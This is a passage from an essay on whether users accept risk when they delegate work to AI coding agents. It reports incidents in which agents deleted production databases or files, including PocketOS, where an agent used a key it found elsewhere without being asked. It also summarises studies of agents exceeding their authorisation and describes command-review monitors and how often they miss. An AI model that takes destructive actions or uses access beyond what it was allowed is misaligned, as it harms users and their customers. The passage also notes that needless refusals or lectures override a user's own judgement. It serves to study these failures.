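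The reports differ on whether he blamed himself. The Register wrote that he accepted responsibility for using Turbo mode, while PiunikaWeb (2025) wrote that he pushed back when other users criticised him for it. His posts fit both descriptions. He thought he shared responsibility with the company, and also that a tool capable of such a mistake should have no setting other than "Off". The story comes mainly from his own account and an 11-minute video. Google confirmed only that it was investigating.

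None of these reports includes his estimate of the chance that the agent would wipe the drive. He may have thought it was one in a million, or he may never have considered it. He had backups, but nothing suggests that he chose Turbo because of them.

### Agreeing to the wrong deletion

Alexey Grigorev might still have lost a database on 26 February 2026 if his coding agent had asked for approval, because he knew which command it was about to run. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he explained that he was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases and keeps a list of them in a "state file".

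Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform behaved as if he had no servers and started creating new ones. He noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing, then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command. This seemed logical to him, since Terraform had made the duplicates, so he let it go ahead. But the old file also listed the live website for his online courses, so the command deleted the site's database, with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

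Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored everything roughly 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. In his own account, Grigorev also says he had earlier rejected the agent's advice to keep the two websites' systems separate, because sharing them would save $5 to $10 a month.

This is a rare case where the benefit of taking a risk can be stated in dollars. Saving $10 a month would come to $120 a year. If losing the database would have cost him, say, $50,000, sharing was worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of losing it by less than 0.24 percentage points. He doesn't mention any such estimate. He wrote that the incident was his fault, and he now runs every destructive command himself.

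### PocketOS: access without acceptance

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of Jer Crane's company PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Nobody had asked the agent to touch the database. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. The agent searched for another key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database's storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, in nine seconds.

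Crane's company had created the key to add and remove web addresses, and he did not know that it could also delete data. He wrote that the company would never have stored the key there if it had known. So Crane had not accepted the risk that came with the agent's broad access, much as the spectator at the motor race had not accepted the danger of a rope he did not know was badly set up.

Crane's instructions also suggest that he had not agreed to let the agent delete the customers' bookings. When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that keeps earlier versions of code, so the rule did not strictly cover deleting a storage volume. But it was clear enough that the rule was meant to stop the agent from destroying things without being asked, and the task did not call for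 deleting anything.

Reports conflict about how much data the company got back. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote in his first account that he had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records and emails. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months. But on 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Abdelwahab also wrote, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back. The later accounts are more convincing on this point because they come from both the company that lost the data and the one that restored it.

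Crane and Railway also disagree about the key. Crane wrote that every Railway key could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

Until the data was restored, hardly anyone could have said whether the deletion was reversible. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. But Railway kept separate copies for disasters such as a data centre fire. Grigorev had made the opposite mistake by assuming that his automatic backups would survive the loss of the database.

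In September 2026, a developer lost 48,218 files to Claude Code after telling it to leave his originals alone. TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that he had asked for eleven repairs, all on copies. Ten went well, but in the last, the agent cleared out an old test folder containing 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the computer. The clean-up followed them to the originals and deleted those too, along with the stored versions git would have needed to restore them. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* found no firm information on how many files he recovered.

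Many people who read his story online blamed him for not keeping a copy elsewhere. He could have protected himself better, but that does not mean he accepted the loss, which he had ruled out in his instructions.

### "Just run it, I'm fine with some risk"

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests. The agent warns that the tests may not work on her computer. She replies, "Just run it, I'm fine with some risk."

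She has not given a probability. She may expect the tests to fail, since their purpose is to find failures, and think it almost impossible that running them could erase anything. "Some" could describe how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. The conversation so far has been about a test run, so the harm she has in mind is probably a few wasted minutes.

She does not mention reversibility either, but "just" suggests that she sees little at stake and expects to be able to try again. The scope is clearest, because "it" refers to this run of these tests. She says nothing about the next task or about other steps the agent might take to get the tests to pass.

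| What the agent might do | What she could lose | Does her sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests, which then fail | A few minutes | Yes, even if failure is likely |
| Replace the results of the last test run | Very little, since she can run the tests again | Yes |
| Change the code so that the tests pass | Time spent checking or undoing the change | Doubtful, since she asked for a run and not a repair |
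| Run the tests on the live customer database | Customers' records | No, unless she knew the tests would use it |
| Post her code on a public forum to ask for help | Control over who has seen it | No |
| Erase the only copy of the project to free space | All her work | No |

Her threshold B/L differs greatly between the first and last rows. Suppose that not having to look into the warning is worth £5 to her. If a failed run would cost her £2 of her time, she should go ahead even if failure is certain. If the only copy of the project is worth £50,000, she should accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it. An agent that took "some risk" to mean 5% in both cases would be far too cautious about the failed run, and would accept a chance of losing the project 500 times higher than she should.

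A user who says she is fine with some risk has not clearly accepted the risk of losing the project. She can do so by saying "I know this could wipe the folder, I have a copy, go ahead." Once she has named the harm, the remedy and the folder, an agent that keeps asking would only get in her way.

### How often agents go beyond their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks that test how well agents stay within what a user has authorised. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authorisation, rebuilt them with imaginary users and accounts, and then varied them to make the tasks.

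Each task has an instruction, a description of success and a list of actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to find out why some code will not compile and to consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there from the user's account. The agent could finish every task without taking an unauthorised action, but nothing prevented it from taking one. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

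The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Among the runs in which the agents finished the job, it was also 19.1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That is probably too pessimistic for everyday work, because they built every task around a known kind of failure and added pressure that might lead the agent astray. Many ordinary requests contain no such trap. But the runs lasted only about five minutes, and a longer job gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

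The researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks to see whether agents are more careful when an unauthorised action would do damage. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether overstepping caused direct harm, for instance because the files were valuable. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would cause harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could easily be chance. Only one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was clearly more careful when harm was possible. A user who says "some risk is fine" may therefore be wrong to trust the agent to notice when the stakes are higher than she meant.

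Agents went wrong more often under ordinary pressures than when hostile messages were planted in the material they were reading (23.5% against 17.6%, in 87 matched pairs). These pressures included vague instructions and outdated instructions that still seemed to apply. A user may leave such an outdated instruction if she tells an agent to delete whatever it likes in a test folder and later puts real work there.

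The boundary is not always clear to people either. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send some show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, the cities, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human judge thought this went beyond the request, but the language model that graded the runs treated the extra details as context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs that both judged.

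Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. They asked in about a third of runs. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. This does not prove that asking prevented the oversteps, because the runs in which an agent asked may have differed in other ways. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, because he always answered and had instructions to refuse every unauthorised proposal. A busy person might have approved some of them. Even if asking accounted for the whole difference, agents that always asked would still have overstepped in 14% of runs.

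### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

An earlier study suggests that an agent can take a risk that the same model would recognise if asked about it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, August 2025) tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers started with 328 records of simulated tasks in which an agent had done something risky. In one, the user's disk was nearly full, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered.

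The researchers described the situation in each record in general terms and asked models whether the action was risky. The models answered yes more than 98% of the time. When the researchers showed them the full record, with the user's request and every command, the models answered yes 78% of the time on average. When the researchers put the models in the agent's position just before the risky step and let them continue, the models acted completely safely in only 13% of cases on average.

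The last figure overstates how often those agents would have done something dangerous in normal use, because the researchers kept only situations in which an agent had already made a risky move, and they counted a run as a pass only if it earned the top safety score. The drop from 98% to 13% is still informative, since all three results came from the same situations. A user who checks an agent by asking "would it be dangerous to delete these files?" may get a correct answer but learn little about what the agent will do.

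Safety instructions raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 9% to 54%. The rate rose to 72% when a second copy of the model, given a general description of what the agent was about to do, reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. The models were better at judging actions than at choosing them, so a separate check helped even though it came from the same model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

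In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, reasoning that this is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worthwhile. Anthropic also acknowledges that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Anthropic generally wants Claude to favour that person's autonomy.

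OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, similarly tells agents to try to avoid irreversible harm when a user's goals are unclear. They should also keep side effects small and make their actions easy to undo where they can, for example by backing up a file first. A model may object to a choice it considers unwise, but should respect the user's final decision.

Under both sets of rules, the agent should run the test without arguing when the developer says "just run it", but check with her before erasing the only copy of her project. The rules are harder to apply when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Antigravity's agent was supposed to be clearing a cache, which would not have called for a warning, and a rule about destructive actions might not have stopped it.

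Some products therefore add a check outside the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a separate model reviews commands before they run. A quick first check approves most of them, and a slower one examines the rest. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Changes to files inside the project skip the review because the user can usually inspect and undo them with git.

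Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. If it caught 83% of dangerous commands, the user's chance of disaster over fifty sessions would fall from 63% with no check to about 16%. That is still too high for files that have no backup.

Antigravity's "Auto" setting instead lets the agent decide whether a command needs approval. This is the less reliable arrangement if the newer models still have the weakness that Tang and colleagues found in the older ones. An agent that has mistaken a whole drive for a cache folder will probably also judge the command safe to run.

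### The price of asking

When an agent asks about everything instead, people soon stop reading the prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 93% of them. At that rate, a typical prompt gives users little information, and they learn to expect that they will say yes. The figure does not show that anyone was careless, since most of the commands were presumably harmless.

A coding agent that asks for permission less often can protect its user better, provided it asks about the right commands. Suppose an agent asks about all 200 commands in a session, and each prompt takes ten seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take the user 33 minutes. If she reads one in ten and approves the rest, she will catch about 10% of the dangerous commands. Now suppose the agent asks only before it deletes, sends or buys something, which happens five times a session, and that these prompts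 cover 80% of the dangerous commands. If she reads nine out of ten of them, she will catch 72% of the dangerous commands and spend less than a minute per session.

Prompts also burden users who have already thought about the risk. In *Is there an option or extension*, a developer using Antigravity complains that the program stops for approval every time his automated test runs a piece of code. He has already checked the code, and he understands the security reasons for the prompts. He wants to switch them off for this one test and keep them for everything else. He is accepting a much more specific risk than someone who says "I'm fine with some risk", and each further prompt about the test makes him repeat his decision. If the program offers only constant prompts or none, he may eventually choose none and so accept risks he meant to keep under review.

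An agent can also be too cautious in its own answers. A user who has made a disposable copy of a database to practise deleting it does not need a lecture about backups. If the agent refuses, it is replacing her judgement with its own on a matter that affects only her. This changes when the loss would fall on others. Even if Crane had told the agent that he was fine with some risk, his customers had not, and they had people arriving on a Saturday morning to collect cars and no record of who those people were.

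Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion avoids some of this trade-off. Its website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent had used a different route, on which deletions took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that route, according to Abdelwahab. The delay does not interrupt anyone, and it works whether the user accepted the risk, misunderstood it or never knew about it. If it had applied, Crane could have undone the deletion himself that afternoon, because he knew about it soon enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Such a delay would not have helped with an email that a customer had already read, so an agent still needs to ask before sending one.
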